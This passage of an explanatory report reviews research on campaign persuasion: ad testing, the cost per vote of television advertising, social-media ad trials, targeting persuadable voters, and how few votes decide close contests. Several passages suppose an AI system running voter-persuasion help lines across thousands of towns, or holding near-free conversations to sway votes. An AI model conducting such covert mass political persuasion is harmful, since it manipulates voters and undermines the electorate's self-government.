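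The main features of the advertisements together explained between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the group of advertisements. The features that worked in one election mostly didn't work in the next, which limits the usefulness of even the highest figure. Facts about a candidate were associated with larger effects on ratings in 2018 and in the down-ballot races of 2020, but not in the 2020 presidential race. So the earlier finding that specific, factual messages worked best in the contest between Trump and Biden may not generalize to other contests.

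One likely reason is that an advertisement's effect depends on what else voters have just heard. Praising a candidate's experience could work well after an opponent has attacked it and do little otherwise. Poor measurement may also hide some patterns, since the assistants often disagreed about how pushy an advertisement was. But the effects of features they agreed on closely, such as the speaker's gender, were no more consistent.

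Campaigns can test advertisements to find the more persuasive ones without a theory of what persuades voters. If true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.51 times the average, the best of six advertisements will typically be about 65% more persuasive than an average one. The practical gain is smaller because tests cost money and sometimes misidentify the best advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each survey respondent, and that without testing would gain one net vote for every $200 of airtime. In these simulations, the best strategy was to spend about 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing alternatives.

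With $1 million, the simulated campaign gained 5,000 net votes without testing its advertisements, and testing added 1,581. With $5 million, it gained 25,000, and testing added 15,197. The richer campaign benefited more from testing because it could afford better tests and show the winning advertisement to more people. The simulations used the ratio of 0.51, so the gains from testing would be smaller if advertisements differ only as much as they did in 2020.

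The simulations also assume that an advertisement that does twice as well in a survey gains twice as many votes on television. Nobody has tested this directly. If one advertisement did best immediately but another had a more lasting effect, a campaign relying on the survey might pick the wrong one. Tests of policy advertisements offer some reassurance, since those that did better in a first test also tended to do better six months later.

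The town's help line could test its arguments the same way, but it has too few callers. If it tried two arguments on 500 people each, chance alone would typically make support differ by about 3 points, enough to hide a real difference of half a point. An AI system that ran help lines in thousands of towns could pool its results. This would work only if the same argument was best in most towns, and the advertising evidence gives little reason to expect that.

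### Television and real votes

The figure of $200 per vote comes from election returns. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2021) combined county results from more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018 with records of how many advertisements each party aired in the last two months before the election. Simply comparing results in counties with more and fewer advertisements would mislead, because campaigns may buy more airtime where they already expect to do well.

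Their solution uses the boundaries of *media markets*, the areas that local television stations serve. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are largely rural neighbours, and Mitt Romney won about 58% of the vote in each in 2012. But Indiana County gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria County from Johnstown and Altoona, so residents can see different numbers of political ads. A campaign is unlikely to have had these border counties in mind when it chose its advertising for a whole market.

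For each county $c$, in a pair of neighbours $p$ and an election year $t$, they estimated

$$\text{vote share}_{cpt} = \beta \times \text{advertising advantage}_{ct} + \text{county}_c + \text{pair and year}_{pt} + \text{error}_{cpt}$$

The county term controls for permanent differences between counties, and the pair-and-year term controls for anything that affected both neighbouring counties in the same election. With both terms included, $\beta$ is the change in vote share associated with a larger advertising advantage.

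In presidential elections, a simple comparison suggested that 100 extra ad airings raised a candidate's vote share by 0.158 points, but comparing border counties reduced the estimate to 0.018. The border-county estimates were 0.038 points for Senate races, 0.055 for governors, 0.084 for House races and 0.352 for state treasurers, about whom most voters presumably know very little. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of respondents couldn't place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, while 47% couldn't place the House candidates.

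The advertising seems to have changed minds more than it changed who voted. In the border counties, advertisements for one office had no consistent effect on races for other offices. If they had been bringing more of a party's supporters to the polls, they should have helped its candidates in those races too. A party's advertising advantage also had no detectable effect on its supporters' turnout relative to the other party's.

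Sides and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining a vote by combining these effects with the average cost of an advertisement in 2016 and the average population of the markets where campaigns advertised. They estimated about $365 per vote for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. By their estimate, a $10 million advantage in one state would gain a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, enough to change the 2016 result in Michigan, Wisconsin or any of three other states.

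These prices are imprecise. Even if the costs and populations are correct, chance error in the Senate estimate alone gives a range of about $150 to $310 per vote. The method also assumes that nothing else affecting votes varied with advertising between neighbouring counties. The researchers checked this by testing whether future advertising predicted earlier results, and it didn't. This is good evidence for the assumption, though not as strong as randomization would provide.

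The method measures an *advantage* in advertising. If both candidates buy another $10 million of equally effective airtime, neither gains. Opponents usually match each other's advertising, so the average balance between the parties was close to even in most kinds of race. This pattern fits John Zaller's argument that opposing campaigns cancel each other out. A vote therefore costs $200 only while the other side doesn't respond.

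Evidence on how long advertising effects last is mixed. Sides and colleagues found that summer advertisements had no effect on the result, which fits the idea that persuasion fades. But September advertisements mattered about as much as October ones, which is hard to reconcile with the Texas experiment, where the effect of television advertising disappeared within a week. Perhaps the effects of repeated advertising last longer than those of a short burst, but neither study tested this.

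### From a survey answer to a vote

An advertisement that moves survey answers by more than a point moves actual votes by far less. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues estimate that watching an advertisement affects survey answers about 100 times as much as one television impression affects votes. They calculated this factor from the price of a vote rather than by measuring the same advertisements' effects on both survey answers and votes.

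They assumed that an impression costs about 3 cents and that half of viewers vote, so reaching one voter once costs 6 cents. They then took the Senate price of 200 dollars per net vote. A conversion is worth two net votes, so

$$\frac{0.06 \text{ dollars per voter impression}}{200 \text{ dollars per net vote}} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.00015$$

or 0.015 percentage points of vote share. In Swayable's surveys for offices below president in 2020, the average effect was 1.51 points once the researchers had converted the 0–10 answers into votes for or against. Dividing 1.51 by 0.015 gives about 100.

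The result depends heavily on the assumed price. If reaching a voter cost 3 cents instead of 6, the factor would be 200. For presidential advertising, the *Online Appendix* gives a factor of 130 using the price of $365 per vote, and 60 using an estimate of $170 from earlier work by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti. The result could therefore be off by a factor of perhaps two or three. The two sides of the comparison also come from different advertisements, and the Senate price is based on races going back to 2000.

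A survey respondent has agreed to watch a video, while a television impression may count someone who is looking at a phone or has left the room. The factor combines this inattention with fading, differences between audiences, and any tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the researcher wants. The calculation can't separate these, so it doesn't show that 99% of persuasion fades by election day.

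Dividing every survey result by 100 would therefore be a mistake. Someone who has a ten-minute conversation with a help line has certainly received the message, so inattention should account for much less of the gap. The factor also applies to a single impression, so the total effect on a voter who sees an advertisement twenty times may be much closer to the survey result. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns at normal levels of advertising, which supports adding the effects of repeated impressions together, up to a point.

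### Taking the advertisements away

Trials on social media tested the effect of removing political advertising. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. During the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of a random group of users with other advertisements. The study enrolled 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

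Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates or six other main outcomes. The turnout result was precise enough to exclude changes larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The article's text gives this limit as "0.0069 percentage points", but 0.0069 is a proportion, and no sample of this size could be a hundred times more precise.)

The null result for vote choice is less informative than it seems. Democrats mostly saw advertisements for Joe Biden, and Republicans mostly saw ones for Donald Trump. If both sets worked, removing them would have reduced both candidates' votes and left the overall balance about the same. Also, only 26% of the presidential advertisements were meant to persuade, while 46% were meant to raise donations.

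Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect within each party. They estimated that seeing the advertisements gained a user's own party 2.0 net votes per 100 users, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The parties had spent about $1.39 more per user on advertisements for the user's own side than on advertisements for the other side, so the gain works out at 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30. That interval includes zero and both television estimates, which are 5 net votes per $1,000 for Senate races ($200 per vote) and about 2.7 for presidential races ($365 per vote). The best estimate from this "null" experiment is about $70 per vote, cheaper than television, assuming that advertisements for the two parties have equal and opposite effects.

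Earlier trials of online advertising were even less precise. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized precincts and delivered more than 1.1 million impressions, with little effect on the Democratic vote share. They considered this estimate reasonably precise, but when Allcott and colleagues converted it into net votes per 1,000 impressions, the result was −0.4 with a standard error of 8. Hewitt and colleagues' assumptions about television imply an effect of 0.15, which is far too small to detect with a standard error that large. The trial was precise enough to show that one modest campaign barely mattered, but it provides almost no evidence about whether advertising is worth its price.

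Allcott and colleagues list four trials besides this one, from the United States, Germany and Mexico. None of the five found an effect distinguishable from zero, but four of the five estimates were positive. Averaging these with the 2020 Facebook result, weighted by precision, gives about 0.44 net votes per 1,000 impressions, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.80. This is weak evidence of a positive effect, because the Facebook trial supplies 84% of the weight and the contests differ greatly. But none of the six null results shows that advertising does nothing.

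Averages can hide effects on turnout too. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, randomized digital advertising among 2 million voters and detected no change in average turnout, although the effect differed between groups. Suppose turnout rises by half a point among one candidate's supporters and falls by half a point among an equal number of the opponent's. Average turnout stays the same, but the first candidate gains one net vote for every 200 people across the two groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticizes research on digital platforms more broadly for often neglecting such differences. But searching many subgroups can turn up differences by chance, so differences that researchers predicted beforehand are more convincing.

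### Can both "zero" and $200 a vote be right?

The two findings are compatible. Ten television impressions at 0.015 points each would have an effect of 0.15 points, close to Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 for late contact in general elections. Both effects are minimal, but a campaign can buy the ten impressions for 60 cents per voter.

The numbers are compatible with a price of $200 per vote, but the Facebook trial was too small to confirm it. At that price, the trial's spending should have gained about 0.7 net votes per 100 users, which is less than the standard error of 1.1. Detecting such an effect reliably would have taken about 500,000 participants, or about 1.7 million at the presidential price of $365.

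## Who the swing voters are and whether campaigns can find them

A conversation that changes almost no votes on average could still reliably change a few people's votes. If a campaign knew which one voter in twenty it would convert, canvassers could skip the other nineteen. Journalists call such people swing voters, but a *swing voter* is someone who could plausibly choose either side, whereas a *persuadable voter* is someone whose choice a given contact would change. A book chapter from Brookings (2016) reports finding only one earlier book chapter and no journal article on swing voters, although each election cycle brings hundreds of articles about them.

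### Undecided, switching and persuadable voters

Some swing voters are undecided, meaning they tell pollsters they haven't chosen. Others switch, either during a campaign or from one election to the next. Neither being undecided nor switching makes a person persuadable. In Erie County, social background predicted many undecided voters' choices, so a leaflet may have had little effect on those choices. A committed partisan, however, may change sides after learning something new. In the 2020 message tests, much of the movement came from partisans.

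Campaigns often assume that undecided voters are the persuadable ones. Working America's 2016 script for North Carolina, which Kalla and Broockman reproduce, told canvassers to explain the presidential candidates' records to undecided voters. Voters who said they supported Donald Trump got only a flyer and one sentence endorsing Hillary Clinton. The null result for the presidential race in North Carolina is therefore weak evidence about whether the full case would have moved Trump supporters there. In Ohio, canvassers did make the full case to Trump supporters.

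The number of undecided voters shrinks as the vote approaches. Vote switching between elections is hard to measure from results alone. The Democratic share of the two-party presidential vote fell by about 3 points between 2020 and 2024. If exactly the same people had voted both times, at least about 3% of them would have had to switch from the Democrat to the Republican. But millions of people voted in only one of the two elections, so differences in turnout could explain some or all of the change. The share who switched could also be well above 3% if many people moved in each direction.

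Voters in a multiparty system have more ways to switch. In the first round of France's 2012 presidential election, about 44% voted for candidates who didn't reach the runoff. Two weeks later, they had to choose one of the two finalists or nobody. A far-left voter who switched to François Hollande hardly needed persuading.

Persuadable voters are the hardest to count, because a trial measures only a difference:

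$$\text{average effect} = \text{share converted} - \text{share driven away}$$

Kalla and Broockman's average effect for personal contact near a general election was 0.58 percentage points. The conversations could have won over 0.6% of voters and driven nobody away, or won over 10% and driven away 9.4%. If half the placebo group supports the candidate, the average alone is compatible with any share won over from 0.6% to 50%. A campaign can gain from targeting only if the true share is some way above 0.6% and it can tell beforehand which voters it would win over and which it would drive away.

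### When the polls swing and the voters don't

A swing in the polls may not mean that many voters have changed their minds. In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in the Huffington Post's polling average. After their first debate on October 3, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls. Commentators took this as a real loss of support for Obama, but Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the change was in who answered the surveys.

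Obama led 51–42 in the Pew Research Center's September poll, and the candidates were tied at 46 in its October poll. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or the October poll had reached more Republicans. Pew interviewed different people for each poll, so the polls can't show which explanation is right.

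Gelman and colleagues therefore interviewed the same people repeatedly, through daily surveys on the Xbox gaming platform. Their analysis covers 83,283 people who answered at least once before the debate and gave 336,805 interviews in all. Everyone stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part, so the debate couldn't affect those answers.

This group was very unrepresentative, with 93% male and two-thirds under 30. To correct for that, the researchers divided the electorate into cells, such as male college graduates aged 30 to 44 in California who were Republican, conservative and had voted for McCain. They estimated Obama's support in each cell, using a model that draws on data from similar cells when a cell has few respondents, and weighted the cells by their share of the 2008 electorate. Obama's estimated support fell by 6 points in the four days after the debate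 when the cells were based on demographics alone, but by only 2 to 3 points when they also included party, ideology and past vote. Most of the apparent swing occurred because Democrats had become less willing to take a survey.

A second panel, run by the research organization RAND, supports this. RAND paid 3,666 people two dollars per interview and got answers from about 80% of them, so its sample hardly changed from week to week. Obama's support there never fell below 51%, while in Pew's polls it dropped from 55% to 48% of the two-party vote.

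In the Xbox panel, 12,425 people answered in both the week before the debate and the week after. After weighting the results, the researchers estimated that 3% had changed their answer. Only 0.5% moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% moved the other way. Most of the rest moved between a candidate and "other", which included the undecided. The direct switches between Obama and Romney changed the margin by about 0.6 percentage points in Romney's favor.

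"Mythical" is still too strong. A real fall of 2 to 3 points in Obama's two-party share cuts his lead by 4 to 6 points, and he won by about 4. Gelman and colleagues also acknowledge that other panels recorded much more individual switching, though most of it cancelled out. And something other than a single debate might persuade more people to change sides.

Contact from a campaign can change who answers a later survey. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, studied 56,000 Wisconsin voters whom a 2008 campaign for Obama had randomly assigned to visits, calls and mail. Only 12,442 answered the follow-up survey, and the visits made infrequent voters less likely to answer. If visits annoyed some of a candidate's opponents into ignoring the survey, the remaining respondents would look more favourable to the candidate even if nobody had changed their mind.

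### What a persuadability score has to predict

American campaigns start with the *voter file*, a list of registered voters built from public records. It typically includes each person's age, address and record of which past elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Some states add party registration or race. Kalla and Broockman had party registration for voters in North Carolina, for example, but not in Missouri.

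A campaign surveys a sample of people on the voter file, fits a model that predicts their preferences from the recorded details, and applies it to everyone else. This gives each voter a *support score*, such as a 50% chance of favouring the Democrat. A voter with a score near 50% may be torn between the candidates or may be a firm partisan about whom the file contains little information, so the score alone can't identify who is persuadable.

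Commercial data don't solve this problem as easily as talk of "big data" implies. Kalla and Broockman, citing Eitan Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), write that many campaigns can't see a voter's race on the rolls and usually can't identify a voter's position on an issue unless that person answers a survey. Targeting the wrong people can also lose votes. According to Druckman's *Persuasive Political Targeting* (2023), Hersh and Brian Schaffner found that appeals aimed at particular groups gained little support within the group and lost support among outsiders who received them.

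A persuadability score has a harder job than a support score. Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if voter $i$ would support the candidate after a visit and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for a world without the visit. The score has to predict

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

which is 1 for someone the visit converts, −1 for someone it drives away and 0 for everyone else. A campaign can check a support score by asking the voter. Nobody can check $\tau_i$, because the voter either got the visit or didn't. The best an analyst can do is compare visited and unvisited people who have the same recorded characteristics $x$:

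$$\tau(x) = E[Y \mid \text{visit}, x] - E[Y \mid \text{placebo}, x]$$

Machine-learning methods estimate this for many combinations of characteristics at once. A simple version trains one model on the people who got the visit and another on those who got the placebo, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's. The method still needs a randomized trial, and an error in either model carries over into the difference.

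Such trials have to be large. In a close race with $n$ survey respondents split evenly between visit and placebo, the standard error of the average effect is about $100/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. For the difference in effect between two halves of the sample, such as older and younger voters, it is $200/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a difference takes four times as many respondents as detecting an equally large average effect. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 35,000 respondents.

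Surveying people before the visits makes the estimates much more precise, because people's earlier answers explain most of their later ones. In Working America's August trial in Ohio, 428 people answered the election-day survey, and using their earlier answers cut the standard error for the presidential race from about 5 points to 2. With that much precision, about 5,600 respondents would be enough to detect the 3-point difference. The follow-up surveys in Working America's Ohio, North Carolina and Florida trials each had about 330 to 460 respondents.

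Small trials can easily make a group of voters look persuadable when it isn't. Among North Carolinians who leaned towards neither party, canvassing appeared to lower support for Clinton by 31 points, with an interval from −55 to −6. Kalla and Broockman calculated eleven such estimates for independents across their trials, so one misleading result is unsurprising. If visits had no effect on anyone and an analyst split the 428 Ohio respondents into ten equal groups, the group that looked most responsive would still typically show an effect of about 10 points, and a campaign that sent all its canvassers to that group would gain nothing.

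Campaigns can combine many trials to get a large enough sample to look for persuadable voters. Working America's *How 1,200 Persuadable and Democratic Base Voters in Battleground States* describes a persuasion model that draws on dozens of randomized canvassing trials from the previous decade. The organization used the model to choose 762 people in five states for conversations in the winter of 2019–20. This approach works only if people who responded to one candidate's campaign will respond to another's years later, and Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence of subgroups that were persuadable across elections.

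Even very large trials may find only small effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* tested an $8.9 million advertising programme aimed at moderate voters with little political information, whom the campaign considered persuadable. Over eight months, the programme raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among those whose scores leaned towards Joe Biden. This effect on turnout doesn't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate.

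### Asking voters first in Oregon

A campaign can sometimes find persuadable voters without estimating $\tau(x)$ if it knows of a fact that should matter to them. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, many voters who supported abortion rights wrongly believed that the Republican incumbent did too. Two pro-choice organizations used a survey to find voters who supported abortion rights, then corrected the mistake by mail and phone.

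Rogers and Nickerson (2013), in *Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?*, report that the campaign lastingly corrected the beliefs of a third of the misinformed participants, and that some changed their vote accordingly. Kalla and Broockman put the effect on vote choice at 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.16 to 6.64. Only two of their 29 late-campaign estimates, including this one, were distinguishable from zero. They caution that it could be a fluke, since chance and mild publication bias would produce about two such results. The corrected beliefs make a fluke less likely, because the campaign was supposed to change votes by changing those beliefs.

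The conditions were unusual. The incumbent was out of step with his state on an issue that voters cared about and easily understood, and many of his supporters didn't know it. The survey also kept the message away from opponents of abortion, who might have liked him better for it. But most people don't answer surveys, which limits how many voters a campaign can reach this way. If a fifth of the town's voters answered a survey about the reservoir, and half of them held a mistaken belief that favoured building a new one, there would be 100 people to contact. An effect of 3.9 points would convert four of them and change the margin by eight votes.

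### Working America changes its list

When no such fact is available, a campaign can run a trial partway through the race and redirect its canvassers according to the results. Writing for Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, Kalla and Broockman call these experiment-informed programs. In Working America's version in 2016, the process went roughly like this:

1. Canvassers ran a placebo trial among voters from the file.
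2. The follow-up survey measured which kinds of voter had responded well and which had responded badly.
3. Canvassers concentrated on the responsive kinds for the rest of the campaign and stopped visiting the others.
4. Further surveys tested whether the new list worked.

In North Carolina, the flyer for the Democratic candidate for governor attacked the Republican incumbent over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The trial suggested that the flyer helped the Democrat among Black voters and hurt him among white voters, which Working America hadn't expected. The group then took many white voters off its list. Kalla and Broockman saw the same pattern in the follow-up, which is the best evidence that the difference is real. The estimated overall effect was 3.5 points, but its uncertainty interval still reached slightly below zero.

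The policy brief *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, by Kalla and Broockman, states that targeting by experiment gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. At the television advertising price of $365 per net vote, those extra votes would have been worth about $20 per conversation.

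The brief doesn't name the state, but the Ohio results in their article reproduce the figure. The estimated effect was 2.75 points with the new list, against −0.03 points in the earlier trial. Since each conversion is worth two net votes, the gain per 100 conversations is

$$2 \times \left(2.75 - (-0.03)\right) \approx 5.6$$

If this is how they calculated it, the figure is very uncertain. Combining the errors of the two estimates gives an interval from about −4 to 15 net votes, so the better list may have added nothing. The script also changed, from a standard one in the August trial to a longer one in October, in which canvassers asked about voters' economic worries and shared their own experiences. The longer script could account for some of the gain.

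The follow-up study in Ohio was also weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares opinion changes among visited and unvisited voters. This is valid only if the two groups' opinions would have changed in parallel without the visits. Kalla and Broockman looked for different trends before the visits and found none, but the standard errors in that check were more than twice as large as the estimated effect of the visits. Canvassers had reached only about 160 of the 3,545 people in the study. Comparing those 160 only with people whom canvassers had tried to visit gave a similar effect of 3.2 points, which is somewhat reassuring. Kalla and Broockman urge caution about the result.

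Results elsewhere were less encouraging:

| Race, after retargeting | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, president | 2.75 | 0.30 to 5.20 |
| Ohio, Senate | −0.83 | −4.84 to 3.19 |
| North Carolina, president | −1.00 | −3.94 to 1.94 |
| North Carolina, Senate | 2.50 | −3.38 to 8.38 |

Even if all four true effects were zero, there would be about a one in nine chance of at least one result as clear as Ohio's. The average effect was about 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.0. According to the brief, targeting also produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in another state's Senate race. The only other state with a follow-up study in the article is North Carolina, where the Senate estimate is 5 net votes per 100, with an interval from −7 to 17. The initial trials in Florida and Missouri found no clear average effect, and Kalla and Broockman conclude that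 campaigns can use the strategy to find responsive groups only in some elections.

Timing is another difficulty, because a trial has to finish early enough for a campaign to use its results, and the people who were most responsive in August may not be the most responsive in the final weeks. The policy brief reports that Working America's responsive groups stayed responsive until election day, but its evidence is the same pair of follow-up studies.

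### What a better list can add

Targeting can turn an average effect of zero into a gain if some people respond well to a message and others respond badly. Suppose the help line's argument for patching raises support by 4 points among 200 of the town's voters and lowers it by 1 point among the other 800. Talking to everyone wins eight voters and loses eight. Talking only to the 200 improves the margin by 16 votes, because each of the eight converts also takes a vote from the other side. If the help line uses an imperfect score to pick 200 people, and half of them belong to the wrong group, the margin improves by only 6 votes.

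A list of voters to target can't help if the argument has no effect on any of them. The 2016 advertising experiments found little difference between audiences, which suggests that many campaign messages have almost no effect on anyone. In that case, someone trying to sway votes would do better to look for a new argument, as the organizations in Oregon did, than to keep looking for people who respond to the old one.

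Where the average effect is clearly positive, as in many ballot measures, targeting saves effort but wins fewer votes than contacting everyone. An argument that raises support by 3.2 points would gain 64 net votes if the help line reached the whole town. Reaching only the most responsive fifth would gain about 26, even if they were twice as persuadable as average. Campaigns still target because canvassers and airtime are expensive. If an AI system could hold another conversation at almost no cost, the main reason to skip a voter would be the risk of driving that voter away.

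## How few votes decide a close contest

To change the winner of a two-way vote, someone has to get slightly more than half as many of the winner's voters as the margin to switch sides. In Florida in 2000, 269 voters switching from George W. Bush to Al Gore would have made Gore president. But contests that close are rare, and people usually can't identify them until the votes are counted. Counting afterward how few votes would have changed the result therefore makes a contest look easier to steer than it was.

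### Some very close results

Americans choose their president through the *Electoral College*, in which nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there. A few states with narrow margins can therefore decide who wins. For each of four presidential elections, the table shows the smallest combined margin, from official returns, in any set of states whose loss would have left the winner without a majority of electors. These totals count only whole states, although Maine and Nebraska award some electors by district. The table also includes Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty and two contests from November 2026.

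| Contest | Margin (votes) | Share of votes cast | Conversions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 0.01% | 269 |
| Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, president, 2016 | 77,744 | 0.6% | 38,875 |
| Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 42,918 | 0.4% | 21,461 |
| Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 229,766 | 1.4% | 114,885 |
| Quebec referendum, 1995 | 54,288 | 1.2% | 27,145 |
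| Mississippi, US Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.6% | 2,806 |
| Minnesota's 1st District, US House, 2026 | 317 | 0.1% | 159 |

If Joe Biden had lost Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020, he and Donald Trump would have tied at 269 electoral votes each, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president.

The 2026 figures are not final. The Mississippi count is as of 12 November, from Higham's *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (2026). The Minnesota figure, from ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026), includes a recount that changed the margin by only seven votes, but the state had not yet certified it. Some state legislative races were even closer. Four new members of the New Hampshire House each won by one vote, according to a Boston Globe count quoted in Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who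 Won by a Single Vote* (2026). In a district representing the city of Franklin, the Democrat Vivian Marie Hall was three votes behind on election day and one vote ahead after the recount, according to Wisniewski's *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote* (2026).

A margin in votes is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the electorate. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* (2026), an unofficial compilation, lists a Texas House race with a margin of 5,581 votes, almost the same as Mississippi's. But far fewer people voted in the Texas district, so its margin was nearly 2% of the vote, over three times Mississippi's percentage. Florida's race for attorney general had a slightly smaller percentage margin than the Texas race, but that amounted to 151,877 votes. The margin in votes should matter to an influencer who can pay for a fixed number of conversations,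 while the percentage should matter to one who can reach a fixed share of the electorate, as the town's help line does.

### How rare these margins are

According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, more than 410 US House races between 1976 and 2022 had margins under 3% of the votes cast. There were about 10,400 House races in those years, so about one in 25 was that close. More than 85 Senate races from 1976 to January 2021, roughly one in ten, also had margins under 3%.

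Very few elections are tied or decided by a single vote. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) covers 16,577 congressional and 40,036 state legislative election results. One of every 89,000 votes in the congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote. In the state legislative elections, which are smaller, the figure was one in 15,000. Only one of the congressional races had a one-vote margin, according to HowStuffWorks' *6 Times a Single Vote Really Did Change an Election*.

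Mulligan and Hunter found that among congressional races with margins under ten points, all margins were about equally common, so a margin between 0 and 1 point was roughly as likely as one between 5 and 6. If this also holds for the House races since 1976, about one in 780 was as close as Minnesota's 1st District in 2026. With 435 seats at stake every two years, a race that close should occur about once every four years.

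Recent presidential elections have been unusually close. In four of the seven from 2000 to 2024, the runner-up would have won if fewer than one in a hundred voters in every state had switched to them. The exceptions were 2008, 2012 and, narrowly, 2004.

### How many contacts Wisconsin would have taken

Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by 20,682 votes out of about 3.3 million. Converting 10,341 people would have produced a tie, so Trump needed 10,342. At Kalla and Broockman's average of one conversion for every 800 voters contacted, a campaign would have had to make about 8.3 million contacts:

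$$10{,}342 \times 800 \approx 8.3 \text{ million}$$

That is two and a half contacts for everyone who voted, and the figure holds only if a second contact works as well as the first. At their most optimistic estimate, one in 175, about 1.8 million contacts would have been enough. The campaign would still have had to reach more than half the voters, late enough that the effect didn't fade, without provoking a response from Biden's side.

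Florida in 2000 would have been far easier to flip. At one conversion per 800 contacts, the 269 conversions needed would have taken about 215,000 contacts, or one for every 28 voters.

The number of contacts a campaign needs depends as much on the kind of contest as on the margin. If Wisconsin had been voting on a ballot measure with the same margin, where contact converts about one voter in 30 on average, a campaign would have needed only about 320,000 contacts, which it could plausibly make.

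### The chance that one vote is pivotal

These counts start from a known margin, but before the vote an influencer can only estimate how likely each margin is. Researchers have studied the simplest version of this problem, the chance that one vote will be *pivotal*, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. Their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the other voters.

In the simplest model, everyone else flips a fair coin. With nine voters, one vote is pivotal if the other eight split 4–4, which happens 70 times in 256, or 27% of the time. For a large electorate, *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) follows an argument by Lionel Penrose. If the other $2j$ voters flip coins, the chance that they split evenly is

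$$\binom{2j}{j}\,2^{-2j} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of voters. The middle step uses Stirling's approximation for large factorials. In the town of 1,000, each vote would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being pivotal. Among Wisconsin's 3.3 million voters, the chance would still be about 1 in 2,300.

Those odds are much too high. If a million people voted by flipping coins, the typical margin would be about 1,000 votes, but Gelman and Katz (2001) point out in *How much does a vote count?* that very few real elections of that size are so close. For a House race with 325,000 voters, the coin-flip model gives odds of about 1 in 700, more than a hundred times the congressional figure of 1 in 89,000.

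The model fails because it treats voters' choices as independent. A recession, a scandal or a popular candidate moves many voters the same way, and these shared influences don't average out in a large electorate. A better model treats the final vote share as uncertain. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of one side's share, so that $f(\tfrac12)$ describes how likely results close to 50% are. Then

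$$P(\text{one vote is pivotal}) \approx \frac{f(\tfrac12)}{n}$$

An election with $n$ voters has roughly $n$ possible results, and one vote matters only at the tie, so the chance that it matters is proportional to $1/n$. With 100 times as many voters, that chance is 100 times smaller, compared with only ten times smaller in the coin-flip model. Suppose a forecast expects an even split, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The probability density at one half is then about 10, so each percentage point near the middle has about a 10% chance of containing the result. Under this forecast, a vote has a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal in the town and about a 1 in 330,000 chance in Wisconsin.

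Gelman and Katz work with the margin instead of the vote share, which gives the equivalent formula $2p(0)/n$, where $p$ is the density of the margin as a share of all votes. They apply it to an election with 10,000 voters in which a forecast gives one candidate 54%, with a standard error of 3 points. The formula gives about 0.00055, or 1 in 1,800. (The paper prints 0.0055, which is ten times too large.)

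Real elections fit the second model better. Mulligan and Hunter found that one-vote margins become rarer as elections get larger, except among the very smallest elections. Gelman and Katz compared the margins of presidential contests in every state from 1960 to 2000. Percentage margins shrank only slightly as states got larger, much less than they would have if voters had flipped coins. A state with four times as many voters therefore typically had nearly four times the margin in votes.

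### Presidents, recounts and courts

In a US presidential election, a vote has to be pivotal twice:

$$P(\text{pivotal}) = P(\text{state is needed}) \times P(\text{state is tied} \mid \text{state is needed})$$

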